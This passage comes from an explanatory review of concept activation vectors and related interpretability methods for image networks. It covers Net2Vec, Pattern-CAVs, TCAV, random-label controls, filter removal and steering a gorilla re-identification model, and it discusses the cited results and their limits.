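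Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared five ways to obtain a vector. A classification vector separates images with the object from images without it. A segmentation vector is trained to match the object's outline, as in Net2Vec, but on images both with and without the object. A mixed vector is the average of these two, and a joint vector minimises both losses at once. The Pattern-CAV is the difference between the average responses to images with and without the object. The researchers fitted each kind of vector twice, once with separate weights at every position and once with equal weights at all positions, as in Net2Vec. In each table cell, the first number is for separate weights and the second for equal weights.

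| Vector | Normal accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.829 → 0.848 | 0.551 → 0.571 | 0.161 → 0.186 | 0.938 → 0.957 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 → 0.728 | 0.590 → 0.607 | 0.231 → 0.225 | 0.990 → 0.993 |
| Mixed | 0.831 → 0.848 | 0.571 → 0.586 | 0.193 → 0.205 | 0.957 → 0.968 |
| Joint | 0.815 → 0.821 | 0.544 → 0.547 | 0.147 → 0.152 | 0.961 → 0.956 |
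| Pattern-CAV | 0.804 → 0.823 | 0.535 → 0.539 | 0.143 → 0.155 | 0.908 → 0.913 |

With equal weights, the classification vectors lose 28 percentage points of accuracy when the background changes, and the segmentation vectors lose 12. The segmentation vectors are much less accurate before the change but more accurate after it. If the classification detectors still reject 85% of images without the object, a hard accuracy of 0.571 means they find only about 29% of the objects on new backgrounds. The same calculation gives about 49% for the segmentation vectors, so neither detects objects well under these conditions.

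#### How much of the loss comes from the background?

The new images are also unnatural. The object has a cut edge, the lighting may not match, and a car may be larger than the building beside it. Responses in a late layer depend on large areas of the image, so the new background also changes the responses at positions on the object. Some of the loss would therefore occur even if the detector didn't use the background as a cue. Cutting a car from one road and pasting it onto another in the same way would measure this part of the loss.

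The fixed cutoff may add to the loss. Without the road, which used to raise the sum, a car can fall below the cutoff even if it contributes as much as before. The detector does depend on the road in that case, but its vector may still rank images with pasted cars above images without cars. A measure that covers all cutoffs would show whether it does.

These problems affect both kinds of vector, so they don't easily explain why the classification vectors lose so much more. The images that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated point to the same difference. For "boat", "car" and "horse", the images for the classification vectors contain more water, road and grass than those for the segmentation vectors. For cars, the classification vectors tend to respond to wheels and the road beneath them, while the segmentation vectors respond to shiny metal across the whole car. Net2Vec's two "dog" vectors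 probably have different neighbours for much the same reason.

However, fitting to outlines doesn't remove the problem. Schwalbe and colleagues found that detectors fitted this way often rely on the background too. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report that segmentation vectors also tend to favour textures, so a car detector could respond to shiny metal on other objects.

The other two measures need a baseline. If every position contributed the same positive amount, the segmentation score would equal the average share of the image that the object covers. A score of 0.225 is therefore far above the baseline for an object that covers 3% of its images, but below it for one that covers 30%. The segmentation vectors also have an advantage on this measure because they were trained on the same kind of mask.

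Robustness is even harder to interpret, because a vector that detects nothing can score high. A random direction in 100,352 dimensions is almost at right angles to any given change, so it would score about 0.997, which is higher than any vector with separate weights scores for a new background. High robustness is therefore useful only in a vector that also detects the concept.

Equal weights improved both accuracies for all five kinds of vector. This makes sense because the same filter can detect a wheel on the left or right of the image, whereas separate weights for each position must be learned from 50 examples. For "building", the classification vectors often respond to the upper corners of the image, perhaps as a check for sky. Equal weights reduced this reliance on position but didn't eliminate it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that filters can respond differently near the edge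 because convolutional layers add an empty border around the image.

### The choice of example images

The images that define a concept also determine which cues are available to the detector. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) fitted CAVs for the same 32 concepts to ADE20k and to Pascal, two of the collections in Broden. Each concept appears in more than 1% of the images. The CAVs were fitted on the last features before the output of a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes.

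The detectors worked well on new images from their own collection, with a mean area under the curve of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.08:

| | Ceiling | Box | Pole | Bag | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two vectors | 0.267 | 0.086 | 0.059 | 0.006 | −0.024 |
| Area under the curve, ADE20k | 96.6% | 83.0% | 89.0% | 79.4% | 92.6% |
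| Area under the curve, Pascal | 93.0% | 80.1% | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.8% |

This layer has 512 features, so the similarity between random directions would typically be within 0.04 of zero. A mean of 0.08 over 32 concepts is probably not due to chance, but it is very low for two vectors labeled with the same concept.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom images often show a person or animal on a bed and little else, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

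Low similarity between the vectors doesn't prove that they detect different things. If two filters always respond equally, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same result for every image, although the vectors are at right angles. Many filters in a layer have correlated responses, so quite different weights can produce similar outputs. Testing the ADE20k detector on Pascal and the Pascal detector on ADE20k would be more informative. If accuracy fell sharply, at least one detector would depend on something specific to its own dataset.

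The choice of image collection also affects the labels given to single filters. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran Network Dissection with ADE20k and with Pascal, and found 123 filters that passed as detectors in both. By the count in their appendix, 69 of these received very different labels. Filter 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 filters scored above 0.04 for both labels, so few of them detect both concepts.

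#### The images without the concept

Some of the difference between two CAVs is due to chance, because researchers usually draw the negative images at random. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images, so using four times as many roughly halves the typical deviation. This makes the vector more stable, but not necessarily a more accurate description of the concept. If nearly every horse stands on grass and few of the random images contain any, adding random images will produce a stable vector that still partly represents grass.

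The choice of negative images can change what the vector means. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, fitted CAVs for features that doctors use to assess skin lesions, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. The detectors reached accuracies of only 50–65% with random images as negatives, and 60–75% with images in which doctors had marked the feature as absent.

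But vectors with opposite meanings were now often most similar to each other. "Regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with every other concept. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the shared negative images and don't trust these vectors to represent their concepts. We would also expect this similarity if both vectors had learned to tell lesions with visible vessels from lesions without them. Using regular vessels as the negatives for irregular ones would force the detector to learn the difference.

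### Concepts that occur together, and concepts in one place

In photographs, it is hard to say which cues a network could have learned to separate. Nicolson and colleagues therefore made an artificial collection, Elements, in which they control the colour, shape, texture and position of every object. They trained one network on each of three versions and compared the CAVs for "red" and "triangle":

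| Training images | Similarity of "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|
| All combinations equally likely | no positive similarity |
| Only triangles can be red | slightly positive |
| All triangles are red, and nothing else is | almost as high as between two vectors for the same concept |

No image in the third version can show whether a detector responds to red or to triangles, and training on these images doesn't push the network to separate the two. Telling them apart requires a blue triangle or a red square, not more images of the same kind.

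Vectors for concepts that exclude each other had negative similarity. An object in Elements has only one colour, so the vector for "red" also represents "not green" and "not blue". The negative similarity was weaker with six colours than with three. Nicolson and colleagues doubt that such neat groups would appear in natural images, where concepts rarely divide so cleanly.

Position can become part of a concept in the same way. A CAV with separate weights for each position has a length at each position,

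$$S_p = \sqrt{\sum_k v_{k,p}^2},$$

which shows how strongly the detector weights that part of the image. When all the striped objects in the examples were on the left, the lengths were close to zero on the right, so the vector meant "striped, on the left". With stripes in all positions, the average over 30 vectors was even. The individual vectors were still uneven, in a different way for each random set of negatives.

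In the skin images, for example, the vector for "dark borders", a black area at the edge of a photograph, had most of its weight at the top of the image. When Nicolson and colleagues flipped some of the examples at random, accuracy improved, but the weights became only slightly more even. Net2Vec weights every position equally, which rules out this bias, apart from any effects of the image border.

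### Random labels

Another kind of control measures how much a detector could learn without the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed it for language in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from a language model's activations, then trained classifiers to predict random labels, with each word keeping the same label wherever it occurred. A classifier can learn these random labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on the random labels.

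| Classifier | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible classifier is hardly better than the linear one at the real task but much better at memorising, which supports using weighted sums. The linear classifier still memorises a good deal.

Accuracy on random labels depends on the activations as well as the classifier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model instead of a trained one. The classifier evidently memorises words more easily when the activations identify them clearly.

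The method doesn't transfer directly to images because photographs, unlike words, usually don't recur in new data. If every photograph gets its own random label, no detector can predict the labels of new photographs, however flexible it is. In *To See or To Please* (2026), classifiers for three vision-language models stayed at chance on random labels, with mean accuracies between 0.478 and 0.486. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports similarly poor results with shuffled labels for object classes, dog breeds, counting and spatial arrangement, and treats them as support for its classifiers. Such tests are useful for catching errors, such as the same image appearing in both training and test sets, but are little help in judging how much the classifier can memorise.

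A closer equivalent would give random labels to whole groups of images. Researchers could label a random half of 365 scene classes "yes" and the rest "no", then test on new photographs of the same scenes. How far accuracy rose above 50% would show how well a weighted sum can learn an arbitrary grouping from what the layer already represents.

Even a control with random labels can't rule out that a detector relies on a spurious cue, such as the grass in pictures of horses. Randomizing the labels breaks their link to the grass as well as to the horse, so a detector that responds only to grass would do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, just as a horse detector would.

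### Categories other than objects

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran the false-positive experiment and all three alignment measures on objects only, while Ramaswamy and colleagues compared collections using objects and parts. For colours, shapes and textures, the evidence on concepts that occur together comes mainly from the artificial images in Elements. Nicolson and colleagues also examined position for stripes in natural photographs. Crabbé and van der Schaar shuffled the labels for bird attributes, many of which are colours or patterns of a body part. None of these studies applied its controls to Broden's materials or scenes as categories.

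Some of the controls don't suit every category. Broden's scene and texture labels cover the whole image, so there is no background to replace. For scenes, it is also unclear what would count as spurious, since a bed is part of what makes a room a bedroom. It is similarly unclear for parts, because the background of a muzzle includes the rest of the dog. Broden does outline colours, but a typical colour appears in nearly every image, which leaves few to use as negatives.

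Materials would be easier to test. Broden includes their outlines, so researchers could move a wooden surface to a new background and check whether the "wood" detector still responds. They could also replace a wooden chair with a plastic one of the same shape to check whether the detector responds to the material or to the furniture. Until someone runs these tests, differences in classification accuracy between categories are hard to interpret. Objects may score higher than materials partly because their surroundings more often indicate what they are.

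## Interventions: does the network use the direction?

A "wood" detector could pass all of those tests and respond only to wood, even if the network doesn't use wood to classify the object in the picture. A detector's score measures only how well its output matches human labels, and doesn't depend on the later layers, which turn the filters' responses into a prediction.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it must change the role that the concept plays in the prediction. Freiesleben objects that Network Dissection tests only the first condition. Net2Vec's set IoU and accuracy also test only the first. Testing the second requires changing the activations, the image or the network itself, and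 measuring the effect on the prediction.

To change the activations as the concept would, researchers need to know the direction in which the concept moves them. The weights that best detect the concept usually point in a different direction.

### Two filters and a distractor

Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to the responses of two filters, and a distractor adds (1, 1). A distractor is anything else that changes the responses, such as noise or an unrelated object.

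| At this position | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 1 − filter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concept | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Distractor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A detector that responds with 1 to the concept and 0 to the distractor needs $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 + w_2 = 0$, so its weights are (1, −1). The concept never changes filter 2's response, but filter 2's weight has the same magnitude as filter 1's because it is needed to cancel the distractor. The concept's own direction, (1, 0), makes a poor detector because it responds with 1 to both the concept and the distractor.

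This is a problem for Fong and Vedaldi's proposal to measure how much a filter contributes to a concept's encoding by its share of the total absolute weight, $|w_k| / \|w\|_1$. Here each filter's share is 50%, even though the concept affects only filter 1. If the distractor added (1, 0.5) instead, the weights would be (1, −2) and filter 2's share would rise to 67%, because filter 2 would respond less to the distractor and so need more weight to cancel it.

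Fong and Vedaldi suggest a second measure, the filter's own set IoU divided by the combination's set IoU. Suppose the concept and the distractor each occur independently at 10% of positions, and a filter fires at a response of 1 or more. Compared with a perfect detector, the ratio is 0.53 for filter 1 and only 0.05 for filter 2. These ratios are much closer to the truth, but they still measure only whether a filter is active where the concept is.

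The weights also depend on the scale of the responses. If filter 1's responses were 1,000 times as large, its weight would shrink to 0.001 and its share to 0.1%, without changing the detector's output. The thresholds in Net2Vec's segmentation detector prevent this, but its classification detector has none.

Now suppose the network computes a class score as a weighted sum of the same two filters. The table compares the true effect of adding the concept with the effect of a step along the detector's weights.

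| Class weights | Adding the concept, (1, 0) | A step along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, the network doesn't use the concept, but the step still lowers the score because it reduces filter 2's response. In the second row, the concept raises the score, but the step has no effect. Moving activations along the detector's weights would therefore wrongly suggest that the first network uses the concept and the second doesn't.

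### Pattern-CAVs

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, estimate the concept's own direction. Where an ordinary CAV predicts the label from the filters' responses, they predict each filter's response from the label. With $a$ for the responses and $t$ for the label, the result is

$$h = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[a, t]}{\operatorname{var}[t]}.$$

For yes-or-no labels, this is the Pattern-CAV, the difference between the average responses with and without the concept. If the distractor in the example is equally common in both groups, it cancels out, leaving (1, 0).

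If the distractor often accompanies the concept, it doesn't cancel out when the averages are subtracted. Suppose it occurs at 90% of positions with the concept and 10% of those without. The difference between the averages is then (1.8, 0.8), while the weights (1, −1) still detect the concept perfectly. A Pattern-CAV therefore removes noise and unrelated features but keeps much of the signal from correlated ones, such as the grass under a horse. More examples with the same correlation don't help. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that Pattern-CAVs did not become more accurate with more training images, and they point out that one counterexample hardly changes an average over 100 images. A classifier can adjust its boundary to such exceptions.

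Pahde and colleagues tested the method on concepts whose true direction they could measure. They added a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and swapped the body part that defines each class of computer-generated birds. The true direction is the difference between a layer's activations with and without the change. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, the Pattern-CAV was significantly closer to this direction than a linear classifier's weights were. The classifier was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

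The result for direction is close to expected, because when researchers add a concept to images at random, the difference between averages estimates the average change. The advantage is still real, because an intervention also needs that average change.

Pahde and colleagues then looked at the filters with the largest absolute weights in each vector for the timestamp. These filters responded to the timestamp in the Pattern-CAV, but to other features in the classifier's vector. So the problem in the two-filter example also occurs in a trained network, and ranking filters by $|w_k| / \|w\|_1$ in the classifier's vector would have put the wrong ones first.

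For deciding whether a concept is present, Pahde and colleagues still consider classifier weights the better choice.

### Sensitivity to a small step

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", the source of the CAV scores that Crabbé and van der Schaar compared with their regions. If $f_k(a)$ is the network's prediction for class $k$, given a layer's activations $a$, its sensitivity on image $x$ to a very small step along a concept vector $v$ is

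$$S_k(x) = \nabla f_k(a(x)) \cdot v.$$

The gradient $\nabla f_k$ lists how much the prediction changes per unit of change in each activation. The TCAV score is the share of a set of images $X$ for which the sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}.$$

Freiesleben reports that Kim and colleagues used this method and found that colours such as red, yellow and blue influence the prediction "fire engine", and that one network associated aprons with women.

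The score measures how often the effect is positive, not its size, so a concept with a tiny effect can still score 100%. Researchers usually take 50% to mean that the concept has no influence, but this assumes that the sign of an irrelevant concept's effect varies from image to image. If only a weighted sum follows the layer, the gradient of a class score is the same for every image, so any direction, even a random one, scores either 0% or 100%.

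#### The "dog" test

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog" in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, whose classes include 117 dog breeds. They used images of dogs, vectors from several fitting methods, and the gradient of each class's predicted probability. If the vectors point towards "dog", the breeds should score higher than the other classes, which serve as the control.

The breeds scored about 70% with every method, while most other classes were near 50%. Some related classes, such as primates, also scored higher. This suggests that the vectors partly represent animals in general, although the effect on primates was weaker for vectors with equal weights at all positions.

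A score of 70% may understate the effect. The probabilities of all classes add up to 1, and the dog breeds probably already have most of that total on a photograph of a beagle. A step towards "dog" can't raise all of them by much, and it may raise "beagle" while lowering "poodle".

The result depends strongly on the layer. Most layers gave similar results, but in several late layers the dog breeds didn't stand out. Detectors usually become more accurate with depth, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to vectors that represent the concept poorly, rather than to missing information. Someone who picked the layer with the most accurate detector could therefore wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the concept "dog".

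#### Networks that have to use the concept

Nobody knows the correct scores in the "dog" test, so Pahde and colleagues trained three networks on ten classes of artificial birds. Each class had one defining body part, and all the other parts varied at random, so the networks had to rely on the defining part. The researchers then measured how far the TCAV score for that part was from 50%.

The Pattern-CAVs reached the maximum distance in all three networks. Vectors from four kinds of linear classifier reached it in ResNet18 but not in VGG16 or EfficientNet-B0. ResNet18 may not be an informative test, since little more than averaging and a weighted sum follows its last convolutional layer, which would push every direction's score towards 0% or 100%. A score of 0% also counts as a complete success, although it would mean that the wing which defines a class makes the network less confident of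 that class.

### Training a network to ignore a direction

Pahde and colleagues also retrained networks that had learned to rely on a misleading cue. To the usual loss they added the penalty

$$\left(\nabla f(a(x)) \cdot h\right)^2,$$

which is large when the prediction is sensitive to the direction $h$ of the cue. If $h$ is the direction that the network uses, the retrained network should be less easily misled.

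Only 1% of the melanoma images in the training data had the added timestamp. In ResNet18, adding it to every test image lowered accuracy from 0.84 to 0.54. This drop is good evidence that the network uses the timestamp, and measuring it requires no concept vector. Retraining with the penalty tests whether a particular vector captures what the network uses. The table shows accuracy when every test image contains the cue. The control is a network trained without the penalty.

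| Network and cue | No penalty | Best of four classifier vectors | Pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The Pattern-CAV did better than the best of four alternatives in three of the four cases. But in ResNet18, the penalty on the timestamp also lowered accuracy on images without a timestamp, from 0.84 to 0.76. The vector evidently included something that the network needs for its real task. Real sticking plasters in the photographs had hardly affected the accuracy of these two networks, and none of the vectors improved it.

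Penalising a random direction would be a useful further control, because it would show how much of the improvement comes from the penalty itself.

### Removing single filters

Another way to test whether a filter matters is to remove it and see which predictions get worse. Freiesleben describes a 2018 follow-up to Network Dissection in which Zhou and others did this. Removing units had little effect on a network's overall performance, but performance on individual classes fell by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case.

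Freiesleben does not find this convincing evidence that units represent concepts. In one ResNet, up to 37 units count as airplane detectors, and he expects that removing all 37 would only slightly reduce the network's ability to recognise airplanes.

That prediction doesn't follow from the removal of single units. Suppose a network recognises an airplane whenever at least one of three filters fires, and all three fire on every airplane. Removing any one filter changes nothing, but removing all three stops the network from recognising airplanes. So a network may use a filter even if removing it causes only a small loss. This kind of redundancy is likely in AlexNet, where three conv5 filters each detect both dogs and cats fairly well. A better test of Freiesleben's claim would be to remove whole groups of filters and compare the loss with that from removing random groups of the same size.

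Removing a filter can also show that it matters for a concept it doesn't respond to. In the last row of the class-score table, the network uses the weights (1, −1). Without filter 2, the distractor and the concept would each raise the score by 1, and the network would start to confuse them. Filter 2 meets Freiesleben's condition about the concept's role in the prediction, but not the one about being active when the concept is present. The network may use a filter with a large negative weight in a fitted detector in the same way, but the fit doesn't show whether it does, because it doesn't use the network's later weights.

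Changing how a network trains gives broader evidence about single filters. Freiesleben cites experiments in which Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss to make units respond more or less selectively to particular classes. Performance fell when units became more selective and could improve when they became less so. Networks evidently don't need a dedicated unit for each class, which fits the large gains that Fong and Vedaldi found from combining filters.

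### Learning both directions together

The unsupervised method by Doumanoglou and colleagues learns two vectors for each concept. The decoding direction $w_i$ consists of the weights that detect the concept, and the encoding direction $s_i$ is what the concept adds to the activations. They assume that the activations at position $p$ are a sum,

$$x_p = S\alpha_p + D\beta_p + c,$$

where the columns of $S$ are the encoding directions, $\alpha_p$ contains the strength of each concept at that position, $D\beta_p$ is the contribution of distractors, and $c$ is constant.

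If $z_{p,i} = w_i \cdot x_p$ is the detector's output, a formula from earlier work estimates the encoding direction as

$$\hat s_i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[x_p, z_{p,i}]}{\operatorname{var}[z_{p,i}]}.$$

This is the Pattern-CAV formula with the detector's output in place of the human label, so it also works for unlabelled concepts. In the two-filter example, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0) if the concept and the distractor occur independently. Net2Vec's classification vectors could be converted the same way, which would give a more meaningful measure of each filter's share than the weights do. Doumanoglou and colleagues extend the idea to many concepts at once and learn both sets of vectors jointly.

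The method tests whether a concept influences a class by moving the activations along the encoding direction and measuring the change in the predicted probability. The score ranges from −1 (consistently negative influence) to 1 (consistently positive influence). The same test with random directions serves as a control, and a concept counts as influential only if its effect differs significantly from the effects of the random directions. The method recovered the correct pairs of directions in synthetic data where the pairs were known.

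Random directions are a weak control here because the search favours directions that affect the prediction. It does this by matching places where a detector is uncertain with places where the network's prediction is uncertain. Significant influence shows that the search succeeded, but not how often an ordinary human concept has such an influence.

The two directions also show which parts of an image contribute to a prediction through a given concept. The contribution at each position is the concept's strength there, given by the decoding direction, multiplied by the concept's effect on the class, given by the encoding direction. With class weights of (0, 1), the contribution would be zero everywhere, even where the detector finds the concept without error.

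### Steering a model that recognises gorillas

Steering means adding a concept vector to the activations, letting the rest of the network run, and observing how the output changes. It takes a finite step along the vector, unlike TCAV, which uses a derivative. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) steers a model that recognises individual gorillas in camera-trap images. The model is a transformer based on DINOv3, so the results apply to convolutional filters only by analogy. It was trained to place images of the same gorilla close together, without labels for sex or age.

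Linear detectors could nevertheless read both sex and age, with an area under the curve of up to 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age on gorillas that neither the model nor the detectors had seen in training. Sex was about as easy to read before the model had any training on gorillas, so the detectors' success can't show whether the model uses sex to recognise individuals.

To test whether the network uses the direction, Nolting and colleagues scaled the detector's weight vector to length 1, multiplied it by a strength $\alpha$, and added it to one layer's activations at every position in the image. They then found the most similar other gorilla by a vote among the five nearest images. They excluded images of the same gorilla because these are so close together that adding the vector could not have changed the result.

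At a strength of 16, 24% of the images switched from a match of the same sex to one of the opposite sex. Nolting and colleagues used two controls:

- Random directions of the same strength, with five random seeds, produced fewer than 4% of such switches.
- To check that steering hadn't simply scrambled the activations, they measured the distance from each steered image to its nearest neighbour. Fewer than 1% of the images lay further away than 99% of ordinary images do. At a strength of 64, nearly all of them did.

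This is good evidence that the direction affects recognition, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. For females with an infant, the detector often relied on the infant, so part of the effect could come from the infant rather than the gorilla's sex. Random directions are also a weak comparison, because most correspond to no real difference between gorillas. A better comparison would be a detector fitted to an arbitrary division of the gorillas into two groups.

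Nolting and colleagues steered with classifier weights, which may include components that only cancel distractors. The difference between the average activations for males and females was a much weaker detector, with an area under the curve of 0.77. If steering with this difference still changed more matches than the classifier weights did at the same strength, that would support the argument for Pattern-CAVs in a network using real photographs with no artificial cue.

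Age was almost as easy to detect as sex, but much harder to steer. Substantial changes appeared only at strengths that had already pushed many images outside the normal range. Nolting and colleagues explain that gorillas of the same age group form tighter clusters, so moving an image out of its cluster tends to produce activations unlike those of any real gorilla. The weak effect therefore doesn't show that the model ignores age, only that two concepts with nearly the same detection score can respond very differently to the same intervention.
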